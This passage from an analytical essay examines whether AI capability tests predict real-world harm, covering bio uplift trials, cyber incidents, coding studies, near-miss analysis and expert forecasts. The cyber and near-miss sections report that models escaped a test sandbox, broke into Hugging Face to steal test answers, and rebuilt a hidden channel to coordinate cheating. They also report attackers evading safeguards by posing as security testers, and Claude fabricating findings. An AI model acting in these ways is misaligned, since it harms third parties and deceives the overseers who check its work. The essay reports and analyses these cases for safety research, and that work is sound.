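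Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a procedure in order or recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm require only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They also note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems.

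These figures show that many people can learn, but most of them learned from teachers. The trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed at a task that depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks in up to 156 hours, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work.

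The participants' own views give some support to the idea that there is a practical barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped, while the internet group increasingly thought that AI would have helped. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they never showed a model what was in front of them.

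Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. That is still a reasonable reading of the success rates, but the reanalysis weakens it for the DNA task, where 31 people failed because of a wrong design and 17 because of the bench work. The two positions are also closer than they sound, because lack of practice can be a strong barrier for someone with eight weeks but a weak one for someone with two years. An eight-week trial can't show whether a barrier stops people or only delays them.

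Automation may also let an attacker avoid some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting sequences past screening, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. All the agents outperformed the median expert on each task. The researchers then ran the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot, and any error messages. The model's programs assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs.

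The simulation underestimated the model's performance in the laboratory, apparently because the human assistant there kept returning error messages until the program ran, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its own work. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The check also doesn't measure uplift, because there was no group without AI. It shows that a model from the same period as the trial could succeed at assembly when it had a suitable robot and a competent assistant, although, unlike the novices, it didn't have to choose the DNA.

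### Novices or experts

Some critics of the trial accept its results but think it studied the wrong people. The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If AI enabled even a tiny share of them to make a dangerous virus, the number of people able to do it would grow greatly. Novices are also easier to recruit, and two randomly assigned groups of them are likely to be similar.

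One reason to study people with some training is that they can ask better questions and notice bad answers, so they may benefit from a model well before beginners do. A developer that waited for novices to succeed would then get the warning late. The people behind the best-known biological attacks also had scientific training. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had graduate degrees in science, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a biodefence researcher. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training to gain more than complete novices, and specialists to gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting.

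The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices and one expert attempt an attack each year, and that AI raises each novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03% and the expert's from 5% to 10%. The risk ratio is larger for the novices, but AI adds an expected 0.02 successful attacks a year among the novices and 0.05 from the expert. With 1,000 novices, AI would add more successful attacks among the novices than from the expert. The right group to study therefore depends on how many novices and experts would attempt an attack, which no trial can measure.

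In this example, no affordable trial with novices could detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.03%, so researchers have to use easier tasks and assume that the effect is similar on harder ones. In studies of experts, participants are hard to compare with each other because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience start from very different levels. Each expert could instead do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. This would compare each person with themselves, but the two tasks would have to be equally difficult, and what someone learned in the first might help with the second.

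OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices and its Critical threshold concerns experts, among other things, so applying them requires evidence about both groups. Graduate students would be sensible participants for the next trials, because they have the basic skills but lack much of the judgement that takes years to acquire.

### Do test scores predict laboratory results?

A benchmark score or a written plan might serve as a surrogate for success in the laboratory, but the published trials don't yet form a series from which anyone could estimate the relationship:

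| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | At a computer | About 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33, PhD-level | Internet | Written plan | 0.37 without AI, 0.64 with it |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Another AI model | Written plan | 6.6 with Kimi K3, 0.4 with Beam |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet | Laboratory | 1 of 5 without AI, 3 of 5 with it |
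| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | Laboratory | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it |

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift estimates directly across different kinds of study. The rows in the table differ from each other in several respects, so a difference in results could come from the model, the participants, the task or the marking.

The study by Zhang and colleagues and the trial by Hong and colleagues are the closest to a matched pair, since both gave novices models from around mid-2025. AI raised success by about 12 percentage points in Zhang's study, which was done at a computer, while success on the main outcome of Hong's laboratory trial was 1.4 points lower with AI. Together they show that a large gain at a computer doesn't guarantee a large gain in the laboratory. They don't show whether models that give larger gains at a computer also tend to give more help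 in the laboratory, which is what a developer needs to know.

Each model generation would add only one point to a graph of that relationship. Some line always fits one or two points perfectly, whether or not the measures are related. Even with ten generations and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.34 to 0.95, so the surrogate might explain from 12% to 90% of the variation.

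Imprecise laboratory results would also make a surrogate look less predictive than it is. The interval for the risk ratio in the large trial implies that a typical chance error would multiply or divide the estimate by about 1.8. Suppose the true effects of successive models typically differed from their average by a factor of 1.5. Then only about 30% of the variation in measured effects would reflect real differences between models. A surrogate that truly explained 60% of those differences would appear to explain about 18%, even if researchers measured the surrogate perfectly. With so few trials, Schultzberg's correction for noise would be very uncertain.

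A useful series of trials would run the same laboratory tasks with several models in parallel, including old and weak ones. The groups could share one internet-only comparison group, which would reduce the number of participants needed. Each model would also take the written tests, and a separate set of novices would use it for tasks at a computer. The main outcome should be something about half of novices can achieve, such as growing cells, because each result would be far more precise than one based on nine completions.

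Testing old models again would also separate improvements in AI from changes in its users. If novices in 2027 do better than those in 2025, the reason might be a better model, better prompting, or better videos online. Researchers could check by giving some of the 2027 participants a 2025 model. An open-weight model would be the most dependable choice, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

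Without such repetition, the results soon go out of date. Laboratory work in the large trial ended on August 22, 2025, the paper came out six months later, and the reanalysis followed in November 2026. By then, OpenAI was about to release GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores about 17 points above the best model's 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test when it came out in 2025. The test has changed since then, so the comparison is rough.

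Negative results from uplift trials go out of date sooner than positive ones. If beginners can do a task with a 2025 model, beginners will probably still be able to do it with that model in 2027, but a failure shows little about what they could do with a later model. Developers who cite the 2025 trial as reassurance about current models are relying on a negative result obtained with earlier models.

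Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve, and Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. If the two organizations used the same set of tasks and included at least one model in common, the results of each new trial could be plotted on the same graph.

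## Testing the same inference where outcomes can be observed

In some fields, such as cybersecurity and software development, evaluators test AI models in much the same way as they do for biological weapons, but can also observe real outcomes. Criminals and spies carry out cyberattacks every day, and programmers finish or abandon their projects. If test scores predict these outcomes, we have some reason to trust similar tests for harms that have not yet occurred.

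AI safety researchers call such a substitute a testbed, a term from engineering. Engineers can't launch a rocket every time they want to check a component, so they put the component in a chamber that imitates the vacuum of space. AI researchers might want to know whether a model will stay honest on questions too hard for any human to check. They can train it to be honest on questions a ten-year-old can answer, then see whether it is also honest on questions that require a PhD. This tests the researchers' methods, which is often easier than testing whether a particular model is safe.

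The vacuum chamber works because engineers know that low pressure affects the component the same way in the chamber as in space. An AI testbed requires a similar assumption that the same causes make the evaluation succeed or fail in both domains. Testbeds can also be easy for reasons that don't apply in the dangerous domain. In one benchmark for finding planted misbehaviour in models, most of the triggers happened to be simple patterns, so methods that looked only for simple patterns did well.

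Suppose, with invented numbers, that we are 50% confident that biology tests are informative, and we then learn that cyber tests predict real attacks. If cyber tests had an 80% chance of predicting attacks when biology tests are informative and a 10% chance when they are not, our confidence should rise to 89%. But if cyber tests had a 50% chance of predicting attacks even when biology tests are uninformative, our confidence should rise only to 62%.

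### Cyber evaluations and real attacks

Cyberattacks are the best testbed so far for dangerous capability evaluations, because the same developers test for cyberattack capabilities and other dangerous capabilities under the same frameworks. Harm arrived sooner in this field than in others, according to CSIS, because an entire attack can take place on computers and because AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

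*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at 16-minute tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the task length models could handle at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the tasks, which run up to 12 hours, could barely measure them. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended systems in the real world.

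*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first well-documented case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its results.

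Anthropic did not name the version of Claude, but the hackers had probably used an older and weaker model than Sonnet 4.5, which came out about two weeks after the company detected the campaign. Few people would have predicted such a campaign from a model that could reliably do only 16-minute tasks. But AISI's figure requires 80% reliability, and a spy who attacks 30 organisations may be satisfied with breaking into five, a success rate of 17%. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The hackers gave Claude a series of small tasks rather than one long one.

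*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a beginner had breached 14 companies, with the two AI agents doing most of the work. In July, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) attributes to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, both with reduced refusals for a hacking test. The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. In November, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google described what it called the first such attack, by hackers whose tools left conspicuous traces.

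*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, provides an outside evaluation for comparison. It found GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in one set and 7 of 11 long attack scenarios in another.

| Disclosed | Test result | What happened | Why the two are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
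| November 2025 | 80% success on 16-minute tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | State-sponsored group attacked about 30 organisations and breached a handful | The hackers probably used an earlier model |
| June 2026 | No clear match | Beginner breached 14 companies | "Claude" and "Codex" each cover several models |
| July 2026 | 19 of 197 challenges, 7 of 11 scenarios (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | A stronger model took part, and refusals were reduced |
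| November 2026 | No clear match | Automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers | Google's name for the system, exploit_agent, doesn't identify a model |

No row compares a released model's score with what attackers did with the same model. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident implies that the capabilities seen in AISI's tests apply in the real world. A single break-in does show that such attacks are possible, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed or whether a model with twice the score would be twice as dangerous.

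The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, so an evaluator who counts all cheating as failure may mistake a dangerous ability for a lack of ability. The scoring rule made a large difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, but more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher estimate is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

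### Why the comparison is weak

The general trend fits the evaluations. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 0 of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about seven times as many such cases as 2025. In AISI's tests, the tasks would become about six times as long in a year if their length doubled every 4.7 months. The similarity between these growth rates is probably a coincidence, because many other things grew over the same period, including the number of people using AI agents and the attention paid to AI hacking.

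As with biological weapons, safeguards can make a correct warning look like a false alarm by preventing the harm it predicted. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got past the safeguards by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences, but others may have given up.

Attackers are also limited to the models they can get. If a developer gives a powerful model to only a few trusted organisations, it may never be used in an attack, however well it scores. Many more people can get an open-weight model, and its safeguards can't be enforced. AISI found that the best open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the most capable closed models. Attacks that a company's filters prevent today might therefore become possible with an open model within a year.

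Investigators often don't know which model an attacker used. *AI Hacking Incidents* identifies the model in only 119 of its 289 cases and treats AI use as confirmed in 146. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not what they do with other companies' models.

The published cases are also a selective sample. Only 57 of the 289 have two or more independent publishers. Companies have reasons to publicise attacks they stopped and to say less about their own failures. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

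Selection can affect the conclusions too. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. But the sample included only banned accounts with enough detail to assess, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). People who run many AI agents at once probably leave more detail than those who ask a few questions, so the sample may overrepresent them.

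A better test would be for AISI to predict, when a model reaches a certain score, what kind of attack investigators will document within six months of an open-weight model matching that score. After several such predictions, we could judge AISI as we judge a weather forecaster, by comparing its predictions with what happened.

For now, the cyber record is quite good evidence that a model that performs long hacking tasks in a test can do some of the same things in the real world. This is directly relevant to large cyberattacks and to AI systems that act on their own. It is also relevant to the parts of a biological attack that happen on a computer, such as designing DNA, but it provides little evidence about growing or releasing a virus.

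### Benchmark scores and programmers' work

Software development offers a harmless way to test the inference from what a model can do to how well people perform with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

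With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and even afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Their optimism was understandable, because the best models at the time could solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software fixes.

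A later study suggests one reason for the gap. METR (2026) asked four software project maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. That estimate allows for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Some of the AI code didn't solve the problem, and some was badly written. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on the models, because the models had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would.

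In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial. With AI, tasks took those ten 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But the trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. It believes AI now saves more time than it did in early 2025, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much.

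Biological uplift trials may soon have the same problem. As people get used to working with AI, those who agree to spend eight weeks in a laboratory without it will become less typical. Researchers could instead compare a new model with an older one whose effect they have already measured.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares two models without recruiting participants. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua tracked 297 of these users and compared them with 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

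Hua also looked at programmers' upgrades to newer models. In the six upgrades with benchmark scores for both models, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher, but the share of accepted changes did not rise significantly after any of them. This is close to the data that surrogate validation requires, with an effect on the score and an effect on the outcome for each upgrade. However, the programmers chose when to upgrade, and six upgrades is a very small sample.

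The study also measured a poor outcome. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had 93% of their changes accepted within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. If a better model lets people attempt harder projects, this measure won't capture the benefit. The study casts doubt on the claim that higher scores mean more finished work, but a validation study needs an outcome that can improve when people do better.

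These studies provide stronger evidence than the cyber incidents about whether a model's skill helps its users, especially the first trial, which randomly assigned real tasks. But a developer can't apply the 19% slowdown to attackers, because the programmers were experts working to high standards, while malicious code only has to work. The coding benchmark made the models look more useful than they were in the trial, whereas the 16-minute figure made Claude look less useful to hackers than it was. People were also badly wrong about whether AI had helped them. That finding applies more broadly, so a biology trial should not rely on participants' opinions of a model.

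### Near misses in nuclear power

Even when the worst outcome has never happened, people can sometimes learn from events that came close. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood what was happening but closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

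Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to analyse such events, which it calls accident sequence precursors. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, leading to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

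Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The second generator works, so nothing happens. For damage to occur, the second generator would also have had to fail, and the staff would have had to fail to restore power in time. Each generator normally fails in 2% of starts. But the two have the same design and maintenance, so the first failure makes the second more likely, and the analysts use 5%. If the staff would be too slow 10% of the time, the conditional probability is

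0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

This is a significant precursor. Ten such events in a year would mean an expected 0.05 accidents, which is more informative than a count of zero accidents. The estimate is credible because plants regularly test their generators, which gives analysts data from thousands of starts. The analysts still have to know which sequences of failures can cause an accident.

### What would count as a near miss for AI

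The Hugging Face incident is a plausible AI precursor. Several barriers failed, including the isolation of the test environment, but Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks earlier as a channel to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated the channel, and they later used it during the break-in. As at Davis-Besse, the first event was minor, and a proper analysis of it might have prevented the second.

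Two outside testers also reported smaller events that summer, according to OpenAI (2026). In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol twice used outside accounts or services without authorisation, and another company's models caused the other 17 events that AISI identified. At Irregular, a model that was accidentally connected to the internet broke into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target.

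Calculating a conditional probability for these events would first require defining the accident. For Hugging Face, it might be an AI system that keeps operating where its developer can't shut it down. Suppose three more barriers would have had to fail, such as detection by the victim, detection by the developer, and the model's lack of goals beyond the test. If each had a 30% chance of failing, the conditional probability would be 2.7%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be one in a million. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, so for now, listing which barriers failed and which held would be more useful.

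Possible precursors to biological harm are harder to judge. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. A refusal shows that one safeguard worked, but not how close the person was to causing harm. The request would be much more worrying if the same person had already obtained materials or grown a related virus.

Analysts need to combine records from several organisations, because an AI company sees the conversation, a DNA supplier sees the order, and the police may know about the person. The public database of cyberattacks relies on published reports, so it will omit most near misses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most of the categories it lists apply only after someone has been harmed. By contrast, nuclear operators in the United States must report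 many kinds of equipment failure even when no one is hurt. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has collected such reports since 1976. AI testers would be more likely to report embarrassing events to a similar body than to the public.

Voluntary reporting can be quick. The unauthorised activity started with an evaluation launched on July 25, 2026. AISI detected the activity on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3, and OpenAI published its account the next day. But this depended on both organisations choosing to disclose it. A count of such reports can't show whether near misses are becoming more common unless the duty to report stays the same and someone records how many tests were run.

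Precursor analysis is the most promising of these methods for AI systems that escape control, because developers can observe many of the barriers and test them repeatedly. For biological attacks, it can show which barriers people get past, but the probabilities for the remaining steps would still be guesses.

### Two biological attacks without AI

Past attacks can show whether a threat model includes the steps that mattered, though they can't validate an AI test score. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had science graduates, money and laboratories. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, and released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993 without causing any known illness. Later genetic analysis matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines. The cult also had trouble producing and spreading its biological agents. It had more success with chemical weapons, and killed more than a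 dozen people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent them. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, equipment and dangerous strain that Aum lacked.

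| Step | Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax | The 2001 letters, on the FBI's account | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a dangerous strain | Failed | Available at work | DNA-screening tests cover one modern route |
| Producing the material | Major difficulties | Trained and equipped | Written tests, and trials with harmless organisms |
| Noticing that something is wrong | Released a harmless strain | Years of experience | Partly covered by troubleshooting tests |
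| Releasing it | Failed to cause illness | Used the post | Not measured |
| Avoiding arrest | Continued for years | Unidentified for years | Not measured |

Evaluators have good reason not to test the release of a pathogen, but a model that fails their other tests could still help there.

Aum's switch to sarin is a problem for threat models that consider one weapon at a time. An attacker blocked from using anthrax may use another weapon, so a threat model should include what the attacker does after failing.

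Two famous cases can reveal a gap in a threat model, but not how often each step stops an attacker. People who gave up early are mostly missing from the historical record, and the technology has changed since 2001. Evaluators could still turn these failures into harmless tests. For example, they could give novices a mislabelled culture of harmless bacteria and see whether those with AI are more likely to discover that it is the wrong strain. An ordinary troubleshooting question starts from a known problem, but in this test the user would first have to suspect one.

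## Expert forecasts and risk models for the steps nobody can observe

Researchers can count how many novices notice that a culture is the wrong strain, but an estimate of the whole risk also depends on numbers they can't count, such as how many people will try to cause an epidemic next year and how often a released virus would spread. Those numbers have to come from judgement, usually that of experts. Since good credentials don't guarantee good estimates, it helps to ask the same experts other questions whose answers somebody can check.

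### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in 1988, and analysts have since applied it to volcanoes, invasive species and public health. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the method, which they call the classical model:

1. Analysts write a set of seed questions, often about ten, from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts know them or will soon learn them, perhaps from a forthcoming government report.
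2. For each seed question, and for each question of real interest, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with even odds either way, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The analysts give each expert a calibration score, which depends on where the true answers to the seed questions fell.
4. They also give an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
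5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.
6. They use these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions of interest.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these stated shares p_k, the shares that actually fall into each bin s_k, and the number of seed questions N. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic behind the calibration score as

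T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would get a T at least this large through bad luck. The information score for one question is

Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the fraction of the plausible range that bin k covers. The analysts average it over the seed questions.

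In an invented example, two experts answer ten seed questions whose answers could plausibly range from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert repeats the same three numbers for all ten questions.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
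| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The confident expert's ranges are about twice as informative, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, when only one should have. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by being precise.

Experts are often poorly calibrated. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 87 experts had calibration scores above 0.05 and 233 did not. About a third scored below 0.0001. Asking experts to rate each other can't replace testing them, because in a review of six panels those ratings reflected experience and publications but not performance.

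### Whether a good record carries over

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions of interest. Analysts can rarely check this directly, because they ask experts when they can't get the answer any other way. Instead, they use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the weighted forecast.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cross-validated the weighted forecasts from the same 33 studies. When they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, the weighted forecast scored better than a simple average of all the experts in 26 studies, a result that would occur about one time in a thousand if weighting made no difference. When they tested the forecast on the same questions that had set the weights, it scored better in 32 studies, but *Expert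 Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) rightly objects that such a comparison may favour the method and need not generalise.

On new questions, the weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple average, but they scored better overall because they were about twice as informative. An analyst who uses the classical model therefore mostly gains narrower ranges and loses some calibration.

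Seed questions also provide less evidence when their answers have a common cause. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strong dependence, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should have failed 5%. AI forecasts are especially prone to this problem. If all ten seed questions were about when models would reach various benchmark scores, an expert who misjudged the general pace of AI progress could get all ten wrong, even though they might understand laboratories very well.

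The test also shows only that skill carries over from one seed question to another. In one study of the Great Lakes, the seed questions concerned fish catches and similar quantities in 2006, and the questions of interest concerned the same quantities in 2025, so it was reasonable to expect skill to carry over. Nobody has an equally close seed question for the number of people who will attempt mass murder with a virus. Colson and Cooke note that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. General-knowledge questions can't replace close seed questions, because experts' performance on them doesn't predict their performance on questions in their own field.

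### The 2025 forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

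| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were a ban on open weights for frontier models, protection against jailbreaks, and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The median expert expected them to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Developers still release capable open-weight models, so the 0.4% forecast assumes stricter safeguards than exist today.

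In the second and third rows, the experts gave a higher risk for a model that does well on a written test than for one that lets half of all non-experts make influenza. This is surprising, because the influenza model removes a large practical barrier, while the other might be of little help to anyone. The difference is small and may be noise, or the experts may have assumed that a model this good at virology would have other dangerous abilities. Either way, the estimates are too rough to rank the two conditions.

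Most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey. The test was in the experts' own field, but predicting the result depended more on knowing how fast AI was improving.

Their mistake has a consequence for the headline figure. Let q be a forecaster's probability that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. The overall risk can't be smaller than the part that comes from worlds where this happens, so

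0.3% ≥ q × 1.5%

and q can be at most 20%. The same person could consistently hold both estimates only by thinking that the condition would probably not be met. Once it was met, that forecaster should have adopted 1.5%, unless other news pointed the other way. (Group medians don't have to obey this rule, though each person's forecasts do.)

### Forecasting the laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that also included questions whose answers were known within months. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the main result of Active Site's 2025 trial, the share of novices who would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

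| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents, median | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The trial's small size cannot explain an error as large as the one in the AI column. If the true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, a trial of 77 people would have produced four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

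Virologists were the least accurate about how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. But they were closer than the superforecasters on how much AI helps. If we divide the second column by the first, they expected AI to multiply success by only 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The trial found a ratio of 0.79. The groups are also small, and when the researchers repeatedly resampled the respondents, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in just over three quarters of the samples.

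In the first survey, respondents underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on paper, and in the second they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. The first error lowers an estimate of risk and the second raises it, so they might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

The respondents who forecast the trial most accurately did not see the danger very differently from respondents overall. The median respondent put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and the 15 most accurate forecasters put it at 0.18%. Estimates varied widely within both groups. Among all respondents, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. An accurate forecast of laboratory work leaves most of that disagreement unresolved, because people can agree about novices' skills and still disagree about how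 many novices want to kill.

Earlier surveys found a similar split. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) analyses forecasts in which superforecasters put the annual risk of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity at about 0.04% for the years to 2030, and subject experts put it at 0.18%. The superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial's results more accurately, but this is only a modest reason to lean towards their figure because the trial involved no attackers.

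Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of opinions also narrowed, which Parry and colleagues describe as growing consensus. However, people who see each other's answers often move closer together whether or not the average is right.

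### From laboratory success to outbreaks

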